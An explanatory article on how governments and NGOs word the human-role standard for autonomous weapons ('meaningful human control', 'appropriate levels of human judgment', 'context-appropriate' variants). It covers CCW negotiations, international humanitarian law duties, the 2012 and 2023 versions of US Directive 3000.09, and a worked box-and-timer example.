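# How governments word the human control standard for autonomous weapons

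## What states are arguing about, and the law and forum behind it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Nearly all hold that people must keep a role in the use of force, but they have never agreed on a word for that role. Since 2012 the US Defense Department has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The British Ministry of Defence, in its 2022 policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, asked for "context-appropriate human involvement". Many other states, along with most campaigners, want the word "control".

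Austria and Russia both support human control, but Austria wants the law to impose it on every army, while Russia wants each state to decide how to apply it. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Austrian delegate insisted that humans "must always remain in control" and asked for talks on a new treaty protocol. The Russian delegate also endorsed human control but said states should choose its "specific forms and methods" themselves. Russia saw no convincing case for any new restrictions.

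### What the weapon does

Armies already own a working example, the sensor-fused artillery shell. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats in Geneva by the British non-profit Article 36, explains how it works using models such as the SMArt 155. A commander chooses an area and a gun crew fires the shell over it. The shell's sensors then search the area for anything that fits a target profile, a stored set of characteristics such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The shell strikes the first object that fits. If the profile relies on engine heat, that object could be a tractor, lorry or school bus. The commander knows where the search will happen and roughly how long it will last, but not which object the shell will hit, and cannot intervene after firing.

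Diplomats call identifying, selecting and attacking a target the "critical functions" of a weapon. A weapon that steers itself or avoids obstacles does not raise the question of human control in the same way. When sensors and software carry out the critical functions, nobody looks at the particular object before the weapon strikes it.

There is less agreement about which weapons count as autonomous. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, noted that there was no agreed definition and that some writers define these weapons by the level of human involvement. Defining them this way can prejudge the debate. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (Human Rights Watch, 2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that "would select and engage targets without meaningful human control". A weapon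 under meaningful human control is then never fully autonomous, so the classification depends on what "meaningful" covers. In September 2026, the UN expert group instead described the weapons by what they can do: "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by an operator. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) found that this description left key questions open.

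Outside the official texts, people often sort weapons by the operator's place in a "loop" of decision and action. With a person in the loop, someone must approve each attack. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while someone supervises and can stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is running.

Official texts mostly avoid these labels because they describe the operator's position but not what the operator knows or has time to do. Article 36's memo describes an operator who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That operator is in the loop but has no meaningful control. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence systems, argues that automating their critical functions has already made human control "effectively meaningless" in some situations. The labels also leave out what people do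 before the attack. A sensor-fused shell is out of the loop once fired, but the commander has already limited it by choosing a small area and a short time.

### The duties in attack, and what the law leaves out

International humanitarian law (IHL), the rules for conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out in the most detail.

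- Distinction: attackers may aim only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: attackers must hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: attackers must take feasible care, which includes checking the target, choosing means that spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

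All three depend on circumstances. As Article 36's memo pointed out, the same building or vehicle can be a lawful target in one place and a protected civilian object in another. Its heat signature does not show the difference. A commander using the sensor-fused shell has to do all the checking before firing, because nobody can call off the attack afterwards. Whether that checking is good enough depends on how much the commander can know about the area and how quickly that knowledge goes out of date.

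A fourth duty, legal review, falls on states well before any battle. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the non-profit takes its name, obliges parties to check whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. To judge whether a commander could use an autonomous weapon lawfully, reviewers have to know which objects its target profile might match by mistake. The duty has gaps, since the United States and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol, and Britain, which is, does not publish its reviews.

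None of these treaty rules expressly requires "human control". At the start of the campaign, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) acknowledged that existing rules neither explicitly prohibit fully autonomous weapons nor explicitly demand meaningful human control over each attack, although the campaign group thought it could argue strongly that such weapons were incompatible with IHL.

British military lawyers and planners could therefore read the same law and reach the opposite conclusion. The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note on unmanned systems, which Article 36 quoted at length, concluded that an aircraft could fire "based solely on its own sensors", with no higher human authority involved, and that "this would be entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles and kept to the rules of engagement. The note said that distinction and proportionality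 would be very hard for a machine to apply, but treated this as a technical problem that software testing and better artificial intelligence could overcome. Article 36 replied that the rules require moral agency, meaning a person who weighs lives against military advantage and is free to obey the law or break it. On that view, better software does not help, because the law has always been addressed to people.

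Because of this gap, the choice of a single noun can affect what is illegal. If states write "human control" into a treaty as a separate requirement, a weapon might meet all three duties in attack and still be illegal because no person controlled it sufficiently. If the same words merely describe how armies usually comply with those duties, they forbid nothing that was lawful before. A text can be vague enough to support both readings, and the UN forum's procedure encourages such vagueness.

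### The forum and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. It has five protocols and 128 states parties. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the parties asked for informal meetings of experts, which were held in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the parties created the Group of Governmental Experts, here the expert group, on what the CCW calls lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The group has met since 2017 and is open to all parties, other states, international organisations and NGOs. Despite its name, government delegations rather than independent specialists make the decisions.

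States at the UN talks decide by consensus, so "any single country can thwart an agreement" (Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). This rule hindered the expert group early on. Its 2020 sessions produced a chair's summary but no agreed substantive report, and in 2021 delegations again failed to agree on conclusions.

The 2023 meeting of the parties gave the group the new task of formulating, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature". The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft known as the rolling text, which went through many versions. In the version of 18 December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), one paragraph listed distinction, proportionality and precautions, and the next began "Context-appropriate human judgement and control". Giving the human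 role its own paragraph encouraged the reading that it was an additional requirement. But delegations were still debating what the phrase meant during the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Earlier that day, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the Turkish delegate said that the references to "control and human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not demand constant direct control over a weapon. Consensus makes it attractive for a government to accept a word while disclaiming its legal force on the record.

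Two months later the parties met for a review conference, held periodically to decide the convention's future work. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Under majority voting, that much support might have carried the proposal.

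*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the proposal under consensus. Magnus Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so the tone is hostile to both powers, but Jurist and the Associated Press confirm the outcome. By Thursday evening delegates had put the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

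The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate its instrument, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding. Delegations have spent a night negotiating a single verb. They also have good reason to be careful about the term for the human role, because it would define what their armed forces may do.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The demand that control be "meaningful" came from outside government, in reply to a minister. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The following month, in *Killer Robots*, the organisation Article 36 welcomed the pledge but asked what it excluded. Article 36 argued that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so if that counts as human control, every conceivable weapon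 is under human control. Thomas Nash, its director, made the same complaint when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began. He warned in International Business Times' *Rage Against The Machines* that Britain risked "sleepwalking into an acceptance of fully autonomous weapons" unless the government explained its commitment.

Article 36 therefore asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set out minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission, and the effects the weapon will have in that area. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) reduced the idea to a requirement that control be more than a person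 pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

The words "individual attacks" in the demand matter as much as the adjective. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but it objected to a weapon that goes on to make multiple attacks, each of which needs a new assessment of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. The organisation did not say how much information is "adequate" or where one attack ends and the next begins, so governments could interpret both loosely.

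As the phrase spread, those two words were often dropped. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted this in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* and asked whether people were supposed to control the weapon system, its critical functions, or the individual attack. For the sensor-fused shell, the choice matters. A commander who decides whether, where and when to fire it can fairly claim to control the system, but nobody controls its critical functions after launch. Whether the commander controls the attack is arguable, and depends on how small the search area is, how short the search is, and how much the commander knows about who is there. Two governments could therefore both endorse "meaningful human control" and disagree about whether this shell, which has been in service for years, meets the standard.

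Even so, the phrase has remained in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes IHL, used "meaningful, effective and appropriate human control" in its report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, which drew on a 2018 meeting of technical experts. In November 2026 it was still calling for binding rules that would preserve "meaningful human control". France, Germany and China also use "control", each with different qualifiers. The expert group started with a different term, "human-machine interaction", which a 2019 principle said should ensure lawful use. The table lists the main rival phrases by date.

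| State or body | Exact words | Document | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | 2012, revised 2023 |
| United Kingdom | "always be under human control" | Lord Astor, House of Lords, quoted by Article 36 | 2013 |
| Article 36 (NGO) | "meaningful human control over individual attacks" | Article 36, *Killer Robots* | 2013 |
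| Expert group | "human-machine interaction" | Guiding principles, in Digital Watch | 2019 |
| United Kingdom | "context-appropriate human involvement" | *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | 2022 |
| Expert group chair | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | CCW GGE on LAWS, rolling text of 18 December | 2025 |
| Expert group | "control and human judgment" | Final report of 4 September, as Türkiye's delegate cited it in the United Nations transcript | 2026 |
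| Russia | "human control over the functioning of these weapon systems" | Statement to the preparatory committee, United Nations transcript | 2026 |
| ICRC | "meaningful human control" | Statement on the review conference, in Jurist | 2026 |

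## How control, judgment, involvement and interaction differ in meaning

The official phrases for the human role use four nouns with different ordinary meanings. Judgment is the mental act of weighing what one knows and deciding. Control is the power to affect what happens. Involvement means taking part in any way, and interaction is only a relation between a person and a machine. Governments define these words in their own ways, but where a text leaves a word undefined, lawyers start from its ordinary meaning.

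Control, judgment, involvement and interaction differ in what the person acts on, when the person acts, who that person is, whether the person must be able to change the outcome, and what counts as failure.

| Question | Judgment | Control | Involvement | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person act on? | The decision to use force | The weapon or its effects | Any part of the process | The machine |
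| When? | Whenever someone decides, usually before launch | Before launch through limits, or in flight by intervening | Any time from design onwards | Any time a person and the machine exchange information or commands |
| Who? | Whoever plans or decides on the attack | Whoever sets the limits or can intervene, which may be an institution | Anyone, including an engineer or a lawyer | Whoever programs, operates or supervises the machine |
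| Must they be able to change the outcome? | Only by deciding whether to attack | Yes | No | No |
| What counts as failure? | Someone decides without enough information or thought | The weapon has effects that nobody could limit | Nobody took part | The exchange never happens, or it misleads one side |

### Which can exist without which

The operator in Article 36's memo, who presses a button whenever a light comes on, has some control, because the weapon does nothing until the button is pressed, but has no basis for judgment. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for an American think tank, compares this operator with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. But the pilot can judge whether firing is lawful by combining data from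 these systems with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation.

Horowitz and Scharre drew three components of meaningful human control from cases like these. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, designers, testers and trainers have made the weapon controllable. Only the third is about control in the ordinary sense. The first two describe judgment, which partly explains why people who agree about the pilot can still disagree about which word to use.

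Judgment can also exist without control. On 1 September 2026 the expert group debated a draft under which people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the attack would comply with IHL. According to the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan's delegate objected that a state could meet this requirement by making the determination in good faith, "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to constrain the weapon afterwards. The delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is "an ability to act".

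Machines can exercise control, as people can. According to the United Nations transcript, the US delegate pointed out at the morning session that weapons have contained "automated measures of control" for decades. Finland's delegate added in the afternoon that a weapon's own software may be able to abort an attack after people no longer can. The word "human" therefore adds more to "control" than to "judgment", which no delegate proposed to leave to a machine.

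Anyone who exercises judgment or control is involved, but a person can be involved without exercising either. An engineer who wrote the recognition software years before a war was involved in every strike that relies on it. Interaction can be just as minor, since a technician who reads a status display has interacted with the weapon. A person can also play a decisive part in an attack without interacting with the weapon, as happens in ordinary air strikes.

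### Who exercises control in an air strike

The researcher Merel Ekelhof described such a strike in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post that draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 people who work in targeting. An F-16 pilot has orders to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target.

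The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound, probably without seeing the compound. The bomb's computer displays a suggested release time, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law. Someone who looked only at the cockpit might conclude that a human had done little more than respond to a prompt.

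Ekelhof argues that control is "distributed" across the people who choose, check and carry out the attack. Horowitz and Scharre also allow for this, provided each person answers for their own part. This describes fairly well how air forces work, but it applies only partly to autonomous weapons. In the F-16 case, somebody examined and approved the specific compound. When a weapon selects its own target, the staff may have approved only a type of object and an area to search.

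### A worked example: radars in a box

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to attack air-defence radars inside a 20 km by 20 km area for two hours. After launch, the weapon selects its own targets and nobody watches it. The area is 400 square kilometres, so the exposure over two hours is 800 square-kilometre-hours. If the commander halves both the area and the time, the exposure falls to 200 square-kilometre-hours.

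Exposure matters because things the commander did not expect can turn up in the box. If civilian radars that the weapon would mistake for military ones appeared at random, on average once in every 400 square-kilometre-hours, the larger mission would meet two on average and the smaller would meet 0.5. The chance of meeting at least one would be about 86 per cent (1 − e⁻²) on the larger mission and about 39 per cent (1 − e⁻⁰·⁵) on the smaller.

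This calculation applies only to objects that move in and out of the box. If a civilian radar stays in the box all day and the weapon can search the whole box in an hour, a shorter mission does not protect the radar, so the commander has to move the box. The US delegate made a similar point in September, preferring a text that let armies adjust the time or place of an attack as well as shrink it.

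The box, the timer and the target profile are a form of indirect control. Nobody intervenes during the two hours, but the limits rule out most of what the weapon might otherwise have hit, as long as it stays within them. The Czech delegate cited limits of area and time as expressions of human judgment, while Pakistan's delegate listed the same limits as measures of control. Both descriptions fit, because a person uses judgment to set the limit at 20 km rather than 40, and that limit then controls where the weapon can operate.

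Applied to this mission, the nouns give different results:

- **Judgment.** A commander who studied recent intelligence about the radars and the people living near them exercised judgment at launch. Nobody exercises any afterwards, so a strike in the last minute rests on a judgment almost two hours old. Ireland's delegate warned that a determination made once, before activation, "becomes progressively less meaningful" as the operation goes on.
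- **Control.** The commander limits where, when and against what type of object the weapon may strike, but not which radar it picks or how many.
- **Involvement.** People planned and launched the mission, so they were involved. They would have been just as involved with a box 200 km by 200 km.
- **Interaction.** It took place when an operator entered the coordinates, even if the operator entered them wrongly.

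A commander can exercise either judgment or control without the other. A commander who copies the boundaries of the weapon's operating area from last week's order without reading the intelligence still has control but hasn't used judgment. Control is missing if the commander studies everything carefully but the weapon has no enforced boundary.

Whether indirect control is enough depends on what people are supposed to control. The ICRC's delegate said that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Article 36 (2025) likewise wrote of human control and judgement "over the use and effects" of these weapons. A small enough box could meet that requirement. However, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that in January 2026 a few observers wanted states to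 retain judgement and control in relation to the critical functions at all times. A strict reading of that position would rule out the radar mission, whatever the size of the box.

A cap on the number of strikes would give the commander more control. Norway's delegate favoured one, after which a person would have to authorise the weapon again. The Czech delegate had argued earlier that day that the number alone is a poor guide to lawfulness, since a defensive system may have to stop many incoming threats very quickly. That is a good reason not to set one figure for all weapons, but a weaker reason to omit a cap for a weapon that seeks out radars. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes to test weapons by time, geography and "discernment". Caps and boundaries will not help if a weapon cannot tell a military radar from a civilian one.

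A radio link to recall the weapon would add direct control, provided somebody was watching and knew enough to use it. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers critical of autonomous weapons, wanted to make "rapid suspension or abortion of the attack" a minimum condition of meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre objected that a thrown rock cannot be called back. If control required the ability to recall a weapon, people would never have controlled most of the projectiles in history, and the requirement would not identify what is new about autonomy.

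### What the adjectives add

"Meaningful" sets a minimum because it excludes an operator who merely responds when a light comes on, but it does not specify what that minimum is. Article 36 chose the word over "appropriate", which depends on context, and over "effective" and "sufficient", which concern an outcome rather than a principle. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) describes three hypothetical states that endorse the term and could sign the same treaty despite interpreting it differently. One requires a person to approve every action the weapon takes, another wants a supervisor who can veto its actions, and the third considers the original programming enough control.

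Crootof, a legal scholar, thinks the phrase "meaningful human control" is usable despite being imprecise. International humanitarian law already forbids weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" without defining exactly which weapons those are, and states settle the borderline cases in practice. But Crootof rejects any reading that puts control ahead of distinction, proportionality and precautions. A commander choosing between a piloted bomber and an accurate guided weapon should not have to use the bomber, and risk more civilian lives, merely because a person flies it.

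"Appropriate" sets no minimum, so the appropriate amount of judgment could be very small, and somebody still has to decide what it is. Stop Killer Robots' delegate welcomed the removal of "appropriate level" from the September draft. The group's position is that the level should always be the same, "which is to say sufficient", and that only the measures should vary.

"Context-appropriate" also leaves the question open, though the draft named factors for states to consider, namely the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. Sri Lanka's delegate feared that armies would invoke "operational context" to lower the threshold, and the term does not prevent this. Yet some dependence on context is hard to avoid, because an exposure of 800 square-kilometre-hours over a city calls for different precautions than the same exposure over open sea.

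"Sufficient" and "necessary" set a minimum only once someone has said what the control is for. Sufficient control is enough to achieve that purpose, while necessary control is required for it but may not be enough by itself. The December 2025 rolling text of the CCW GGE on LAWS called for judgement and control so that both the use of these weapons and their effects would comply with international law. This sets a minimum that changes with existing law. A state that wants a higher minimum has to name another purpose, such as keeping a person morally responsible for each death.

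### Is the argument only about words?

Many people in these talks think the choice of noun hardly matters. In an ICRC post, Ekelhof compared the specifications behind "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "sufficient human control", and found disputes "mostly confined to the margins". The African Group told the expert group that only the substance matters and that it does "not matter what name or term is used". ESIL's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required* endorses this view. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) similarly concedes that "the characterization is more important than the specific term".

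This does not settle the matter, because states disagree on the substance. The ESIL article itself concedes that human control means different things to different states. Delegations also treat the words as different in meaning. According to Pakistan's delegate, the African Group was stressing by September 2026 that human judgment "precedes and informs control". Israel's delegate complained that the phrase "human judgment and control" was easily read as ongoing control over a running weapon.

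The choice of noun matters most when nobody defines it. Ukraine's delegate said that control and judgment were "not entirely defined" in the draft, and that this could be a deliberate strategy. The US delegate wanted the text to reflect "the ordinary meaning of the word control". By the ordinary meanings of these words, a commander who thinks carefully and then launches a weapon with no enforced boundary has exercised judgment and been involved, but has not exercised control.

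Another version of the objection is that the definitions merely repeat the law. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* points out that the law of war already obliges commanders to gather information about the area, the target and the weapon's effects. The objection is right about information, which belongs to judgment, but less convincing about the power to limit a weapon, because a commander can assess an attack in good faith and still have no way to make the weapon conform to that assessment.

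Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, argued that the problem goes beyond vocabulary and that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. The earlier post traced much of the problem to a fixation on the operator at the moment of firing. A treaty could adopt "human control" without specifying who should exercise it or over what, so one army might look for it in the cockpit and another in the planning room.

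## The United States: what “appropriate levels of human judgment” means

US policy specifies that commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force. The Defense Department put this in the central sentence of Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and kept it almost word for word when it rewrote the directive in 2023. The table goes through the sentence phrase by phrase, as it appears in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

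| Words of the sentence | What they settle |
|---|---|
| "Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems" | The rule covers weapons that pick their own targets and weapons that pursue targets a person has picked. Mines, unguided munitions and cyber capabilities fall outside the directive. |
| "will be designed to allow" | The duty concerns the weapon's design, which must leave room for judgment. |
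| "commanders and operators" | Both must have that room. The text does not divide the work between them. |
| "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" | A person must be able to judge, but the sentence sets no minimum. |
| "over the use of force" | The judgment concerns force, which need not mean each movement of the weapon or each object it hits. |

The phrase "designed to allow" requires designers to make human judgment possible, but it does not oblige an officer to use any in a particular attack. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, any treaties that apply, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The armed services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment.

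The directive does not define "appropriate". The US delegation explained the word to the expert group in a working paper dated 28 August 2018, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. It wrote that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" and that the right level can differ between weapons, domains of warfare, operational contexts and even functions within one weapon. Designers can learn from this what to consider, but not how much judgment is enough. The senior officials who review new autonomous weapons decide that. They check whether the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon leave room for judgment, so a commander's judgment before launch can count.

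The directive's central sentence does not mention control, but other parts require a good deal of it. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The interface must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to hunt radars for two hours inside a box 20 km across. US policy requires the weapon to stay within those limits of time and area, which other delegations call indirect control. But the commander chooses the box, and one 200 km across would also satisfy this part of the directive if the commander intended it. Only the law of war and the word "appropriate" could rule out the larger box.

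### Three kinds of weapon

Under the 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons also count as autonomous, although they are designed to let an operator "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch. Crews using these missiles rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that when the seeker switches on, it will detect only the targets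 they chose.

Whether a weapon is autonomous then depends on what counts as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. The radar mission is autonomous because the commander selected a type of object and an area. The same sensor-fused shell could count as autonomous or not, depending on its intended use. A crew that fires it at one known column of tanks has selected a specific group, but a crew that fires it into a valley where tanks may turn up has not.

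None of this guarantees that an operator can override the weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, describes US policy as requiring that commanders and operators can "understand, intervene in, and override" a weapon's functions when necessary. That is stronger than the directive's wording. The directive defines operator-supervised weapons separately, which would be unnecessary if every autonomous weapon needed an override. The closest thing to a general override rule is one of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 text incorporates. It requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". That might not cover a weapon that attacks the wrong radar while working as programmed.

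### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Garamone (2023) wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the Department of Defense's own news report on the revision, that "the core of the directive remains unchanged". This is true of the central sentence. But Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, called the revision the first major policy update since 2012; a 2017 change had only corrected titles and references. A line-by-line comparison with the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) shows that the passages on the human role changed in several places.

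| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Central sentence | "shall be designed to allow" | "will be designed to allow" |
| Who need not intervene in an autonomous attack | "a human operator" | "an operator" |
| Name of supervised weapons | "human-supervised" | "operator-supervised" |
| Choice of targets for semi-autonomous weapons | "human control is retained over the decision" | "operator control is retained over the decision" |
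| Specific target group | No definition | A particular formation or flight, never a type or model |
| Target selection | "The determination that" a target "is to be engaged" | "The identification of" a target "for engagement" |
| Limits on an attack | A "timeframe" | A "timeframe and geographic area", and other constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep within the limits | Stop, or "seek additional human operator input" | Stop, or "obtain additional operator input" |
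| What testing and training must achieve | They "will ensure" that weapons work as described | They "will provide sufficient confidence" of it |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not pick new targets by itself | No such rule |
| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | Any target, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | Only "materiel targets" |
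| Interference by outsiders | "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |

Removing "human" before "operator" changes little in practice, because both versions define an operator as a person and the central sentence kept "human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to several of the new definitions and terms.

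Other edits matter more. The 2012 text required only a time limit on attacks, and the revision tightens this by adding a geographic limit. It also replaces "seek" with "obtain", which is stricter because a weapon that sought human input and got no answer arguably met the older wording. The new definition of a specific target group prevents an army from calling a weapon semi-autonomous just because someone entered a model of tank as its target.

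The 2023 text dropped the 2012 lost-communications rule, which prohibited designing a drone to start choosing targets itself if it lost its radio link. Under the 2023 text, a weapon with such a mode counts as autonomous and normally goes to senior review.

The United States also once used the phrase "human control". It appeared in the 2012 directive's description of target selection with semi-autonomous weapons, and the directive included repeated warnings about "loss of control". The 2023 version contains neither phrase.

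That version may already have been replaced. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary the same month to request details of safeguards in case the rewrite "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement".

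### The 2018 case against "human control"

The 2018 working paper is still the fullest explanation of why the United States prefers "judgment". It starts with unintended engagements, meaning force that hits people or objects nobody meant to attack. In the paper's view, the best weapon is the one that most reliably carries out its commander's intentions. Unintended engagements obviously include accidental attacks on civilians or friendly troops, but the delegation also included attacks on authorised targets when the facts have changed since the authorisation, for example because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. The directive limits how long an attack may take for this reason.

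The delegation then distinguished judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but presses the button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike, it said, exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". Article 36 had used nearly the same example five years earlier to show that control can be meaningless, but the US delegation concluded that control was the wrong thing to measure.

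The delegation also argued that more automation can improve judgment, because an operator freed from basic tasks has more time to understand the wider situation. In some cases, the paper argues, less human involvement may be more appropriate. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control from the pilot when it detects an imminent crash into the ground, and returns it once the danger has passed. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which defend ships and ground sites, have automated functions for targeting incoming missiles and other projectiles, and they hit them faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

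These examples are good but easy, because the software cannot mistake what the operator wants. A pilot about to hit a mountain always wants to pull up, and a ship's crew wants to stop every missile coming at it. A commander who sends a weapon into a large area has intentions about the objects expected there, but may have none for the weapon to carry out if it finds a civilian radar that nobody knew existed.

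The paper's two examples of safe limits both rely on an area or signal that is distinctly military. In the first, the commander confines the weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, where the whole area is a military objective. The delegation compared this to shelling the area with artillery. In the second, sensors look for signals that are generally absent from nature and from civilian objects, such as enemy radar emissions. Both limits work well when the area or signal is as distinctive as the delegation assumed. In the box where civilian and military radars resemble each other, neither the area nor the signal is that distinctive.

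Against the term "human control" itself, the delegation made several arguments:

- Control systems vary so much between weapons that lessons from one may say little about another.
- Existing treaties, including the CCW's own protocols, aim at distinction, proportionality and precautions. Control can serve those aims, but it "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".
- Smart weapons have given states more control over force, because people can set when, where and how a weapon strikes without steering it all the way.
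- Machines are not "intervening moral agents", so commanders stay responsible for their decisions whether or not they have manual control.

The third argument is based on four weapons. Hellfire and Javelin missiles home in on a target that a person has identified. The HARM anti-radar missile and the SMArt 155 shell detect targets by category and guide themselves to any that fit. The delegation held that none of the four hands a decision to a machine. But the department's 2023 definitions distinguish the two pairs, because choosing a category of target is not the same as selecting a specific group.

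"Judgment" can still be a demanding standard. In the Lieber Institute article, Mako and Al-Thani point to Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza, where operators often spent about twenty seconds on each one. Approving strikes by reflex hardly counts as judgment under the 2018 paper's test, even though a person approved every one. But a government that accepts the test can still defend twenty seconds as the appropriate level for the circumstances, and the US wording sets no minimum time.

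### "Good faith human judgement and care"

In Geneva in March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed a new phrase, "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations replied that this was too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law. Varella coordinates Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Lieber Institute article reports the same refusal and wording. According to Mako and Al-Thani, the US argued that the phrase better reflects the flexible standard in the department's policy and still satisfies IHL.

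Most of the phrase came from that policy. The directive has required users to take "appropriate care" since 2012, and the AI principles the department adopted in 2020 call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". "Good faith" was new. It puts the focus on what a commander honestly believed at the time, which favours a commander who made a reasonable mistake. It is less useful for finding out whether the weapon could have done what the commander expected.

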